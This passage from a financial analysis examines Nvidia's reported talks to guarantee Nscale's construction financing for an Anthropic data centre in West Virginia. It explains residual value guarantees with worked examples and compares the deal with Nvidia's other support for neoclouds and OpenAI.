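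The Information and Bloomberg each had a source for the claim that Nvidia was negotiating to support the borrowing for Nscale's West Virginia project. The details of the guarantee's form and of what Nvidia would do after a default come only from The Information. Neither outlet named its sources, so the same person may have spoken to both. Bloomberg's confirmation is therefore weaker evidence than a document or a company statement would be.

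The Information reported that Nvidia's support would cover the value of the 460-megawatt building, while Bloomberg reported that it would help with the campus's electricity and construction costs. The difference may be only in wording, but Monarch needs its own power station, and a guarantee that covered the power station could be billions of dollars larger.

The Financial Times followed with a story on Friday 30 October. Dina uses it for the financing deadline in Anthropic's contract, which explains why Nscale would want a guarantee quickly but adds no evidence about what Nvidia had offered.

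Nscale declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Nvidia did not respond. Anthropic had not commented by the morning of 30 October, according to *NVIDIA ведёт переговоры о кредитных гарантиях для Nscale в сделке с Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

### Why guarantee the building?

The fullest summary of The Information's report is a Chinese-language article by 龙 on Wallstreetcn, *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*. It describes a residual value guarantee, in which the guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount and pays some or all of any shortfall. The guarantee would cover the data centre itself, not a lease or the chips, and would allow Nscale to borrow for the construction at an investment-grade rating.

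Nvidia had already guaranteed the leases of some neoclouds, which assures their landlords that someone will pay the rent if the neocloud fails. Nscale bought the Monarch campus, so it has no landlord. Its lenders would instead worry about how much they could sell the building for if they had to seize it.

The chips would be harder to guarantee in this way. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says lenders have no good reference for what a used GPU will be worth in a few years. A building with a large power supply is easier to value, although one beside its own gas-fired power station in rural West Virginia will have few close comparisons.

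Nscale's two August loans also show that it can borrow for chips at an investment-grade rating. If the Anthropic building were certain to open, Nscale could probably borrow for the chips inside it, with Anthropic's payments as security. SemiAnalysis found that most banks still want a customer or guarantor with an investment-grade rating before they lend to a neocloud, so lenders would look closely at Anthropic's finances.

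The guarantee would differ less from Nvidia's earlier ones than people familiar with the talks suggested to The Information. In August Nvidia agreed to support a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes that agreement, too, as a residual value guaranty. According to Fortune (2026), the agreement supports certain lease and power payments and guarantees the value of parts of the completed site if OpenAI defaults.

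Nvidia had therefore used the form before. What seems to be new at Monarch is the protection for lenders before the building is complete.

### Where "more than $5 billion" comes from

The Information's readable summary and Bloomberg's report, as Dina relays it, put the support only at "billions". 龙 gives a figure of more than $5bn and presents it at first as the expected size of the guarantee. Further down, the article shows that this is an estimate. Building the shell of a data centre costs about $12bn per gigawatt by industry estimates, and the Anthropic building would have 0.46 gigawatts:

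$12bn × 0.46 = $5.52bn

The calculation assumes that Nvidia would guarantee the whole cost of the building, though a guarantor often covers only part. If Nvidia guaranteed 80% of $5.52bn, for example, it would have to pay at most about $4.4bn.

The true figure could also be higher. Without the chips, the full campus and its power plant would cost about $24bn, according to planning documents that Stanciuc reported. That is about $17.8bn for each gigawatt of computing, or $8.2bn for the first building. The $8.2bn includes the building's share of the power plant, which the shell estimate may leave out. If Bloomberg was right that the support would also help with electricity costs, $8.2bn may be the better starting point. 龙 adds that construction costs have kept rising.

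Even $8.2bn is much less than the $30bn or more that Nscale still needs for the Anthropic campus. A $5.5bn guarantee would support less than a fifth of that amount. Nscale would have to raise the rest from chip lenders and shareholders.

### How a residual value guarantee normally works

Residual value guarantees are common in car and aircraft leasing, where the owner of an expensive asset has to worry about its price when the lease ends. Suppose a leasing company buys a car for $40,000 and rents it out for three years. It expects to sell the car for $20,000 afterwards, and the manufacturer guarantees that price. The usual steps are these:

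1. The two companies agree on a guaranteed value, $20,000, and the date or event on which they will test it.
2. The leasing company borrows against the car. Its bank can lend more, or charge less, because the manufacturer has promised a minimum price.
3. The lease ends, and the leasing company sells the car or has someone value it.
4. If the car fetches $22,000, the manufacturer pays nothing and the leasing company keeps the extra money.
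5. If the car fetches $17,000, the manufacturer pays the missing $3,000.

The manufacturer has not guaranteed the customer's monthly payments. If the customer stops paying after a year, the leasing company must deal with that itself, unless the contract also lets it test the guaranteed value after a default.

Most such contracts limit how much of the shortfall the guarantor covers. If the manufacturer covered only the first $5,000, a car that sold for $12,000 would leave the leasing company with a loss of $3,000. The contract also normally requires the owner to look after the asset, because the guarantor does not want to pay for a wrecked car.

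### What Nvidia would reportedly do

Dina and 龙 describe a version that starts much earlier. If Nscale failed to make its construction payments on time, Nvidia would make them instead. Nvidia would also take over the site temporarily and help find a buyer and a new tenant.

A promise to keep paying for construction is closer to what lenders call a completion guarantee, in which a company with enough money promises that a project will reach the point where it can earn revenue. A residual value guarantee on its own gives lenders little protection while a data centre is half-built, because it is hard to say what the asset is worth or who would buy it. The reported terms seem to combine the two guarantees.

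The term "construction payments" is ambiguous in both accounts. It could mean bills from builders and equipment suppliers, in which case Nvidia would bear the risk of cost overruns. It could also mean repayments on the construction loan, in which case the guarantee would protect the lenders but would not by itself get the building finished. 龙's wording fits the builders' bills slightly better, but it is a Chinese summary of an English report, so this is not conclusive.

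Taking over the site would give Nvidia some control over its losses. A bank that seizes an unfinished data centre knows little about completing it and may sell it quickly at a low price. Nvidia knows most of the companies that might want the building, because it sells them chips. It could look for another neocloud to finish the work, or for a large cloud company that wanted the site's power supply.

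Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power, so it expects Nscale to supply and run the chips as well as provide the building. If Nscale failed, the new tenant would have to finance and run the chips, in addition to paying rent, before Anthropic could use the site. Anthropic might also have left by then, since a project that cannot pay its builders will probably miss its milestones.

Dina and 龙 describe Nvidia covering missed payments, holding the site and helping to sell it. The term "residual value guarantee" also implies that if the site sold for less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia would pay lenders some or all of the difference, but neither account mentions such a payment.

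### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the loan, which is close to the estimated cost of the actual building. Suppose an Nscale project company borrows $5.5bn and adds $1.5bn of Nscale's own money to construct a $7bn building. Nvidia guarantees that the building will be worth at least $4.4bn. The project company then defaults with the whole loan outstanding, and a forced sale of the building brings in only $3bn.

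The owners and lenders have put in $7bn and the sale has returned $3bn, so someone has to lose $4bn. The guarantee decides how much of that falls on Nvidia:

| | No guarantee | Residual value guarantee of $4.4bn | Full debt guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders receive | $3.0bn | $4.4bn | $5.5bn |
| Lenders lose | $2.5bn | $1.1bn | nothing |
| Nvidia pays | nothing | $1.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Nscale loses | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |

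Nscale loses its own money in every case, because lenders are repaid before shareholders. With the residual value guarantee, the lenders still lose $1.1bn, the gap between their loan and the guaranteed value. That risk gives them good reason to check Nscale's plans before lending, which they might do less carefully if Nvidia guaranteed the entire debt.

A higher sale price makes the two guarantees differ in another way. If the building fetched $5bn, Nvidia would owe nothing under the residual value guarantee, since the price is above $4.4bn, and the lenders would lose $500m. Under a full debt guarantee Nvidia would pay them that $500m. If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $5.5bn or more, the lenders would get all their loan back either way. (A full debt guarantee would usually cover unpaid interest as well, which the example ignores.)

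Now suppose that Nscale has spent the full $7bn and runs out of money with $1bn of work left. The unfinished building might sell for only $2bn, and Nvidia would then owe $2.4bn under the residual value guarantee. Nvidia could instead pay the $1bn itself, find a tenant and sell the finished building for $5bn. It would then owe nothing more, so its total bill would be $1bn instead of $2.4bn. The lenders would lose $500m instead of $1.1bn.

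Finishing the building would be a mistake if the market for data centres had collapsed. If the completed building sold for only $3bn, Nvidia would pay $1bn to the builders and $1.4bn to the lenders, the same $2.4bn total as if it had sold the site unfinished. At any lower price, finishing would cost it more than selling. A guarantor would therefore want the right to choose between the two, but lenders would probably want to require it to finish.

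After paying, a guarantor can usually claim the money back from the borrower. Nvidia's claim would be worth very little, because the borrower would be a project company that had just lost its only building. Nvidia could recover more if Nscale itself had promised to repay it, but Nscale might be in serious financial trouble by then.

### What a better rating would save

CoreWeave's loans give a rough idea of how much an investment-grade rating saves a neocloud. The margin on its May loan was 2.25 percentage points higher than on its investment-grade loan in March. On $5.5bn of debt, the same difference would save Nscale about $124m a year. The gap of about 3.7 points on CoreWeave's fixed-rate debt suggests a saving of about $205m a year.

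A guarantee from Nvidia could not be expected to bring Nscale's interest rate below Nvidia's own. Nvidia sold bonds due in 2033 at 4.75% in June 2026, according to its filing for the quarter to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026). Interest on $5.5bn at that rate would be about $261m a year, roughly half what it would be at the 9.625% CoreWeave pays on its June bonds. Lenders would probably charge Nscale more than they charge Nvidia, since a residual value guarantee leaves them with some of the risk.

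A saving of $124m to $205m a year is large for a company that expected $307.5m of revenue in nine months, but small compared with the roughly $5.6bn a year the Anthropic building might earn at the profit margin Nscale has shown investors. The guarantee would therefore be worth more to Nscale if it attracted insurers and pension funds that would otherwise refuse to lend than if it only lowered the interest rate.

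Lenders would charge Nscale less because Nvidia had taken on part of the risk that the data centre fails. If Nvidia charged nothing for this, it would be subsidising Nscale.

### How Nvidia would account for the promise

The main American accounting rules on guarantees, ASC 460, generally require a company to record a liability when it gives a guarantee. The liability equals the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what the company would charge an unrelated company for the same guarantee. If losses later become more likely, the company has to record a larger liability, which reduces its profit.

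The company must also tell investors why it gave the guarantee, how long it lasts, what would require it to pay, and the most it could have to pay. This maximum is not adjusted for how likely a payment is.

These two numbers can differ widely. In the worked example, suppose Nvidia sees a 10% chance of the default that would cost it $1.4bn, and expects to pay nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is $140m, and it might record a liability of around that size. The maximum in the notes would be $4.4bn, because Nvidia would owe the whole guaranteed value if the building were worthless. If Nvidia also promised to cover construction bills without a limit, it might have to tell investors that it could not estimate the maximum.

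Nvidia's existing guarantees for neoclouds show how little of this exposure can appear on its balance sheet. Nvidia treats them as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether another company pays what it owes. It revalues them each quarter and records any change under other income. At the end of July it called their fair value "not significant", although it could have had to pay up to $3.5bn. Nvidia does not subtract from that figure the $712m the neoclouds had put in escrow, which is held by a third party and would reduce Nvidia's loss.

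Nvidia might have to account for the Nscale guarantee differently, because a promise about the value of a particular building does not always count as a derivative, even when a similar promise about a missed payment does. Either way, Nvidia would have to disclose the guarantee if it were large enough to matter to investors. A $5.5bn guarantee would add only about 5% to the $108.5bn maximum Nvidia already reports, almost all of which is for the Ohio campus. But it would raise the maximum for neoclouds from $3.5bn to about $9bn.

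When a supplier gives a guarantee as part of a sale, the customer is paying partly for the guarantee, even if the invoice mentions only the product. Under accounting rules, the supplier has to split the price between the two. If Nvidia guaranteed the building as part of a deal to sell Nscale some $16bn of chips, it might have to treat a small part of the chip revenue as payment for the guarantee.

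Taking over the site could have a much larger effect on Nvidia's accounts. A company that directs a project company's most important activities and bears a large share of its losses generally has to include the project company's assets and debts in its own accounts. Nvidia might then have to report the whole building and loan, even if it had guaranteed only part of the debt. It might avoid this if it controlled the site only briefly before selling it, which would give it a reason to find a buyer quickly.

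### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used a residual value guarantee to finance Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, the investment firm that later helped to lead Nscale's chip loan. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture would pay for about $27bn of buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, mostly by selling bonds.

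Meta agreed to rent the campus for four years, with options to extend. It could therefore leave long before the investors' bonds mature in 2049. To protect investors, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the venture, up to a cap. S&P rated the bonds A+, well within investment grade.

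Hyperion shows that bond investors will accept a residual value guarantee on a data centre about five times the scale of the Nscale building. Its bonds pay 6.58%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta was paying on its own long-term bonds at the time. If Nscale's lenders asked for a similar premium over Nvidia's rate, Nscale would pay about $55m a year in extra interest on $5.5bn.

The comparison is less helpful on the risk of default. Meta is Hyperion's tenant, so it can avoid the payment by staying, and it would leave only if it had a better use for its money. At Monarch, Nvidia would have to honour its guarantee whenever Nscale failed to pay. That would be most likely in a bad market for data centres, when the building would also be hardest to sell.

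Hyperion's guarantee also starts only once the campus is operating, so it protects investors if the building is left empty but not if it is never finished. Nscale's lenders would first have to worry about whether their data centre would be completed. Hyperion's investors had much less reason to worry about this, because Meta was overseeing the construction of its own campus and had built many data centres before.

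### The terms nobody has reported

**The fee** could be cash, shares or a promise to buy more chips. Nvidia took warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for its earlier lease guarantees, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. In Ohio, it received a promise that the campus would use almost only Nvidia's AI equipment. The first Monarch building is already due to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, so a similar promise would be worth most to Nvidia if it also covered the other two buildings, or any new tenant after a default.

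The cap on Nvidia's guarantee matters more than the $5bn estimate because it sets the most Nvidia could lose. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in August it might support the residual value of up to 25% of a project. That share would be $7.5bn if the project were the whole $30bn that Nscale needs, but about $1.4bn if it were a $5.5bn building. A separate cap for construction bills would also be important, because they tend to rise when a project is already in trouble.

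**The length of the guarantee** would determine which risks Nvidia takes. A guarantee that ended when the building opened would protect lenders only against a failure to finish it. One that lasted as long as Anthropic's six-year contract would also protect them if Nscale ran the site badly and Anthropic left. If the loan outlasted the contract, lenders would want Nvidia to guarantee the value of an older building with no certain tenant. Nvidia's lease guarantees for neoclouds shrink over five to seven years as the neoclouds pay their rent. The Ohio guarantees also shrink over time but last up to 20 years.

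**The triggers** are the events that would oblige Nvidia to act. A single late payment might be enough, or Nscale might have several months to catch up. It is also unclear whether Nvidia would have to step in if Anthropic left while Nscale was still paying its bills. The contract would also need to specify whether Nvidia would recover its construction spending from a sale before the lenders were repaid. In the example of the unfinished building that sold for $5bn, this would determine who bore $1bn of the loss.

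The Ohio agreement sets much stricter conditions than those reported for Nscale. According to Nvidia's filing, each Ohio guarantee generally takes effect when the lease begins, and the amount grows as SB Energy completes each of nine phases. A guarantee ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, added that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026), so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then.

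If the guarantee depended on Nscale securing financing, Nscale could probably meet that condition by signing the loan and the guarantee on the same day, with each taking effect only if the other did. A guarantee that started only when the building opened would be a much bigger problem, because lenders would have no help from Nvidia during construction, when Nscale would have spent most of their money and Anthropic would not yet owe Nscale anything.

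## How has Nvidia supported Nscale before, and its other customers?

Nvidia had supported Nscale for more than a year before its talks about the Anthropic building became public. It had bought Nscale shares, agreed to invest another $2bn and promised to pay some of the company's rent if Nscale could not. It has helped other customers in similar ways. One guarantee, for an Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to use, could cost Nvidia up to $105bn.

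The sums for share purchases are cash that Nvidia pays upfront and could lose entirely, while the sums reported for guarantees are usually the most it could ever owe.

### Shares in Nscale

Nvidia took part in Nscale's $1.1bn funding round, which Aker led in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale raises $1.1B round backed by Nvidia* (2025). Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Nvidia among the investors who provided $433m a few weeks later in exchange for a right to shares.

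It is less clear how much of this money came from Nvidia. AllMind AI, a financial news aggregator, mentions a direct investment of £500m, or $683m. If all of it went into the September round, Nvidia supplied more than 60% of the total, which would be odd because Aker led the round with $285m. Nvidia may have spread the money over both rounds, or promised some of it for later.

Wallstreetcn, which published 李's article, reported that Nvidia owned more than 5% of Nscale when the company filed for its listing in September 2026. American rules require a prospectus to name shareholders above 5%, so the actual stake could be much larger. At the March valuation of $14.6bn, 5% would be worth $730m.

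In the same month, Nscale agreed more than $3bn of convertible financing, which investors can later turn into shares. Its first public prospectus put Nvidia's part at $1bn, which 李 describes as convertible notes or non-voting shares. Dina reported that the amended prospectus in November put it at $2bn. Nvidia may have doubled its commitment between the two filings, or the first may have left out half of it. Either way, Nvidia was providing well over half of the money.

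$2bn would buy about 7% of Nscale at the $30bn valuation the company hoped for, or almost 14% at the March valuation. The actual share depends on the conversion price. If Nvidia takes non-voting shares, it will benefit if Nscale's value rises but will have no more say in how Payne runs the company.

Although Nvidia has invested in Nscale, Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it priority for chips, better prices or early access to new products. This matters for Monarch because Nscale needs a very large delivery of Vera Rubin systems there by late 2027.

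### The guarantee on Nscale's rent

李 reported from the prospectus that Nvidia also supports about $860m of Nscale's lease obligations. This support makes it easier for a company founded in 2024 to sign a long lease.

Nvidia does not name the companies whose rent it guarantees. But its first such guarantee, which appeared in its accounts for the quarter to October 2025, was capped at $860m, according to The State of AI. The amount matches, so the company was very likely Nscale. By January 2026 Nvidia's lease guarantees for all its neocloud partners came to $3.53bn, so Nscale would account for about a quarter of them.

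The most Nvidia could owe falls over five to seven years as the partners pay their rent. The partners have put $712m in escrow, about a fifth of the total. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 gives only this combined figure, so Nscale's contribution is unknown. If each partner contributed in proportion to its guarantee, Nscale's share would be about $174m.

The maximum barely fell in the first half of 2026, from $3.530bn to $3.529bn. Either the partners had hardly started paying rent, or Nvidia added new guarantees as the old ones shrank. In the first case, Nvidia still faced nearly all of the risk a year after the first deal.

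### Buying what CoreWeave cannot sell

A neocloud that pays its rent and finishes its buildings on time can still fail if too few customers want its chips. Nvidia's best-known promise to cover that risk is its 2025 agreement with CoreWeave. The $6.3bn deal requires Nvidia to buy any data centre capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others until April 2032, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Deal Gives CoreWeave a $6.3 Billion Utilization Backstop Through 2032*.

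Suppose a neocloud has 100 megawatts covered by such a promise and finds customers for only 80. Nvidia would then have to rent the other 20 because demand fell short, even though the neocloud had met all its obligations. A lease guarantee would cost Nvidia nothing in that situation, since nobody had defaulted.

When the CoreWeave deal was new, Nvidia seemed unlikely to pay much under it, because CoreWeave had about $30.1bn of contracted work and said it was short of capacity, not customers. But Nvidia's promise lasts more than six years, so CoreWeave's lenders could count on some income if demand weakened before 2032.

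By 2026 Nvidia had turned this into a much larger programme. SemiAnalysis describes the contracts as "take-or-pay", meaning Nvidia owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress said in August that Nvidia commits to paying for a minimum portion of a neocloud's data centre. At the end of July Nvidia had promised up to $36bn under these agreements. The first $6bn falls in the financial year that starts in February 2027, and the rest extends into the 2030s.

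The neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay $3 an hour per chip. If another customer offers $4, the neocloud will accept, and Nvidia will receive a share of the revenue under certain conditions. If the best offer is $2, the neocloud will supply Nvidia at $3 instead. Nvidia therefore gets the chips mainly when the market is weak, though it can use some for its own research.

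Nvidia has also signed about $20bn of data centre leases in its own name. They last around 15 years and start between early 2027 and early 2029. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia expected to reassign them to other companies, according to Jon Peddie Research. If no company takes them over, Nvidia will owe the rent itself, even if no customer defaults. About $17bn of the $20bn falls due after January 2031.

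Anthropic has already agreed to rent all 460 megawatts at Monarch, so a promise to buy spare capacity would not have solved Nscale's problem, which is getting the data centre built.

### What Nvidia first discussed with OpenAI

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, had the opposite problem to CoreWeave. It wanted far more computing power than landlords and lenders would provide on its own credit.

On 26 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250bn of financing for a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy would develop the site and OpenAI would rent it. Constantin (2026) explained in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that lenders would rely on Nvidia's credit because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating.

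The $250bn would cover OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not the chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia was considering separate financing of $350bn for the chips.

Nvidia's later estimates suggest that the reported $350bn in financing was for OpenAI's first set of chips at the campus, and that it would probably have paid for nearly all of them. The campus's 10 gigawatts of generation would supply about 8 gigawatts to the computers themselves, which the industry calls IT gigawatts. Nvidia expects to earn $150bn to $200bn from each generation of chips installed in the first 4.25 IT gigawatts. At the same rate, filling the whole campus once would cost between $280bn and $375bn.

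Nvidia's filing a month later lists no such financing among its commitments. Nvidia sometimes gives customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders, which is a simple form of vendor financing. But it says this is for investment-grade customers, and OpenAI was not one. The $350bn may have remained an idea, or the two companies may still have been discussing it.

### The guarantee that Nvidia signed

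Nvidia announced a smaller guarantee for the campus, known as PORTS-Pike, on 17 August. According to its press release, SB Energy would build, own and run the site, and OpenAI would rent it for 20 years (Nvidia, 2026). The first stage has 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, and Nvidia has the option to support another 3.75. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5bn in SB Energy.

The $105bn cap was $145bn below the reported $250bn, and Fortune presented the drop as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips. Most of the drop came from covering about half the campus. The $250bn was about $31bn per IT gigawatt for 8 gigawatts, while the $105bn was about $25bn per IT gigawatt for 4.25. Leaving out 3.75 gigawatts therefore explains about $117bn of the drop, and less support per gigawatt explains the other $28bn. If Nvidia used its option on the same terms as the first stage, the cap would rise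 by about $93bn, to almost $200bn.

Accounts differ on what Nvidia is guaranteeing. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* describes a promise about the completed data centres' value. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post published with the announcement, describes support for defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value commitment.

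The agreement probably explains the difference. Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes Nvidia's regulatory filing of 17 August, which refers to the "guaranteed minimum value of a lease". Nvidia has promised that each lease will bring in at least a set amount, whether from OpenAI, a new tenant or a sale. The headline in The Next Web is right that Nvidia does not simply pay the rent whenever OpenAI misses it, but the amount Nvidia could owe still depends on the lease.

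According to The Next Web, which drew on the same filing, a claim would work roughly like this:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. Nvidia chooses a remedy. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it covers the project's costs in the meantime.
3. If Nvidia does not take over the lease, SB Energy tries to let the site again at the same price. If that fails, it tries to sell.
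4. Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed minimum and whatever the new lease or sale brings in.
5. Nvidia asks OpenAI for the money back, because OpenAI has agreed to reimburse it.

OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent, but it could be worth much more if OpenAI defaulted on one lease while the rest of its business survived.

The $105bn limit applies to all of Nvidia's payments combined, however many leases fail. Nvidia's quarterly filing divides the construction into nine phases, so the average would be about $11.7bn a phase. If OpenAI defaulted on an average phase, and a new tenant's lease was worth $8bn, Nvidia would owe $3.7bn.

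### When the Ohio guarantee starts

Nvidia's guarantee takes effect for each phase once SB Energy has finished it and OpenAI's lease has begun. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and Nvidia expects the guarantee to take effect in stages between then and 2030. Nvidia's exposure will probably peak around 2030, when all the phases are open and OpenAI has paid little of the rent. It should then shrink over the 20-year leases.

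The conditions Kress added in November, when Nvidia also listed her as interim chief executive, are compatible with the August filing, since a phase could hardly open without financing, land, power and computing equipment. The equipment condition means that someone must be buying chips for the site before Nvidia guarantees anything.

Financing was one of the conditions still to be met in August. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, a Reuters report by Rooprai and Bautzer, cited people who expected SB Energy to settle the equity first and then borrow the rest, probably through project loans and perhaps bonds. Nvidia will assure the lenders only that a finished building earns a minimum amount.

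Besides lapsing if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, the guarantee lapses on any lease that OpenAI ends in a way the lease permits.

### A site for Nvidia equipment only

In exchange for the guarantee, SB Energy's campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects one generation of its systems there to contain about 1.5 million GPUs. The buildings should last much longer than the chips, so OpenAI could replace the equipment several times during the lease and would have to buy from Nvidia each time.

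The condition is stricter than an ordinary chip order. A customer that buys Nvidia systems in 2028 can normally replace them with AMD's or Google's chips. OpenAI would need an exception to do that at PORTS-Pike, or would have to use another site. The condition could also make it harder to find a new tenant after a default, since a cloud company with its own chips might want the power supply but not the restriction. Nvidia could presumably waive the condition, and would have a reason to if it owed the shortfall.

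Nvidia also expects wider sales to OpenAI. It puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or 16 if Nvidia supports the rest of the Ohio campus. At those levels, it expects roughly $600bn of sales through 2030. That figure is an estimate, and much of it depends on buildings that haven't been built yet.

### $500bn from six financial firms

On 10 August, a week before the Ohio announcement, Nvidia announced a plan to bring in other companies' money for its customers' projects. It would work with six financial firms to create funds of more than $500bn. The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* lists the firms as Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR.

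These firms would raise much of the money from long-term investors such as insurers and pension funds. In an example of how this might work from INDmoney, an investment app, a fund buys Nvidia systems and rents them to an AI developer or cloud company, and the rent repays the investors. Nvidia gets paid when the fund buys the chips, and the customer doesn't need to borrow the whole price.

Nvidia may provide residual value support for up to 25% of what it calls an "opportunity" for some projects, Axios reported. If it gave the maximum to every project in a $500bn programme, it would support $125bn. The actual amount should be much lower, since Nvidia said it would decide project by project.

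The 25% could mean two different promises. Suppose a fund pays $1bn for a project that later sells for $600m. Nvidia would pay nothing if it had guaranteed that the project would be worth at least $250m, but it would pay $250m if it had agreed to cover the first $250m of any loss. Investors would value the second promise much more highly, and Nvidia would pay far more often.

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee concerns buildings and power, but a fund like the one in INDmoney's illustration would also own chips, and supporting their resale value would be riskier for Nvidia.

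The $500bn is a target, and Nvidia has not disclosed how much each firm would provide. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether all of it was new money. At the end of July, Nvidia also had $3.3bn invested in companies that finance infrastructure. It estimated it could lose up to $4.7bn on some of these investments, including money it had promised but not yet paid.

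### Does it add up to $170bn?

Press reports have put Nvidia's support for customers and its investments in them at about $170bn. Nvidia does not publish that total, but three items in its August filing add up to almost the same amount:

| Item | Maximum or promised amount |
| --- | --- |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | $108.5bn |
| Promises to buy neoclouds' capacity | $36bn |
| Investments promised but not yet made | $25bn |
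| Total | $169.5bn |

If this is where the figure comes from, it is a fair summary of Nvidia's promises in August, but it combines very different risks. Nvidia expected to pay $18bn of the $25bn for investments by the end of January 2027, subject to certain conditions, but it may never pay any of the $108.5bn for guarantees. Some of the investments are in companies that may not be customers.

The total excludes the $20bn of leases that Nvidia hopes to pass on, which would raise it to about $190bn. It also excludes investments Nvidia has already made. Nvidia held $47.9bn of shares in mostly private companies at the end of July, more than twice as much as in January. Part of the increase came from higher valuations, but Nvidia had also added $31bn of investments in six months.

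By 25 October, the maximum under Nvidia's guarantees had grown to $118bn, and Nvidia had made no payments under any of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). If the other two items were unchanged, the $169.5bn total would rise to $179bn.

The increase is more striking without OpenAI's Ohio campus, which still accounted for up to $105bn. The maximum for all other partners had risen from $3.5bn to about $13bn in three months. The Nscale guarantee cannot explain this, because the two companies were still negotiating it at the end of October. Nvidia was evidently already guaranteeing much more for other partners than in July. Adding $5.5bn for Nscale would raise the maximum outside Ohio to about $18.5bn.

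Also in November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540bn. This figure is not an update of the $170bn, because it includes orders for the memory and manufacturing that Nvidia needs to make its own products. Those orders came to $279bn in July, and Nvidia would owe much of that money even if it had never guaranteed a customer's debt.

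### Where the Nscale proposal fits

Nvidia's share purchases, convertible investment and lease guarantee for Nscale come to about $3.5bn, if AllMind AI's figure for the shares is right. The new guarantee, estimated at $5.5bn, would bring the total to about $9bn. Per gigawatt, it would be about half the size of Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, partly because the Ohio guarantee covers some rent and power payments over 20 years.

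The main difference is what could make Nvidia pay. In Ohio, that depends on whether OpenAI can afford its leases, and at CoreWeave, on whether customers want the chips. At Monarch, Nvidia could have to pay if Nscale ran short of money during construction, even if Anthropic was financially healthy and still wanted the building.

| Customer | Form of support | Amount | What makes Nvidia pay | Status |
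| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nscale | Shares | More than 5% of the company; reportedly $683m invested | Nothing further | Held in September 2026 |
| Nscale | Convertible financing | $2bn | The terms of the investment, not a default | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Nscale | Lease guarantee | About $860m | Nscale defaults on its rent | Signed, probably in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Promise to buy unsold capacity | $6.3bn | CoreWeave cannot find enough customers | Runs to April 2032 |
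| Various neoclouds | Minimum payments for capacity | $36bn | Other customers do not take the capacity | Signed; first payments could fall due from February 2027 |
| Future tenants | Leases in Nvidia's name | $20bn | The leases start before Nvidia has passed them on | Signed; start between early 2027 and early 2029 |
| OpenAI, through SB Energy | Guarantee of minimum lease value | Up to $105bn | OpenAI defaults, and a new lease or sale brings in too little | Signed in August 2026; starts in stages from 2028 |
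| OpenAI | Chip financing | Up to $350bn | No terms reported | Reported in July 2026; absent from Nvidia's August filing |
| Projects funded by six financial firms | Residual value support | Up to 25% of a project | The project is worth less than an agreed amount | Plan announced in August 2026 |
| **Nscale, for the Anthropic building** | **Residual value guarantee and cover for construction payments** | **Billions; estimated at $5.5bn** | **Nscale misses construction payments, or the building is worth too little after a default** | **Unsigned at the end of October 2026** |

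## Why would Nvidia take this risk, and who loses if it goes wrong?

Nvidia has not explained why it would guarantee debt for a company that has struggled to open much smaller sites. One investor told The Information that Anthropic's role probably explains it, according to Dina. Chip sales and Nvidia's existing stake in Nscale are likely to matter too.

### Customers that make their own chips

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have traditionally been Nvidia's largest customers, but all three are now designing their own server chips so they need fewer of Nvidia's, according to 龙. Neoclouds rarely design chips, so they are less likely to stop buying from Nvidia.

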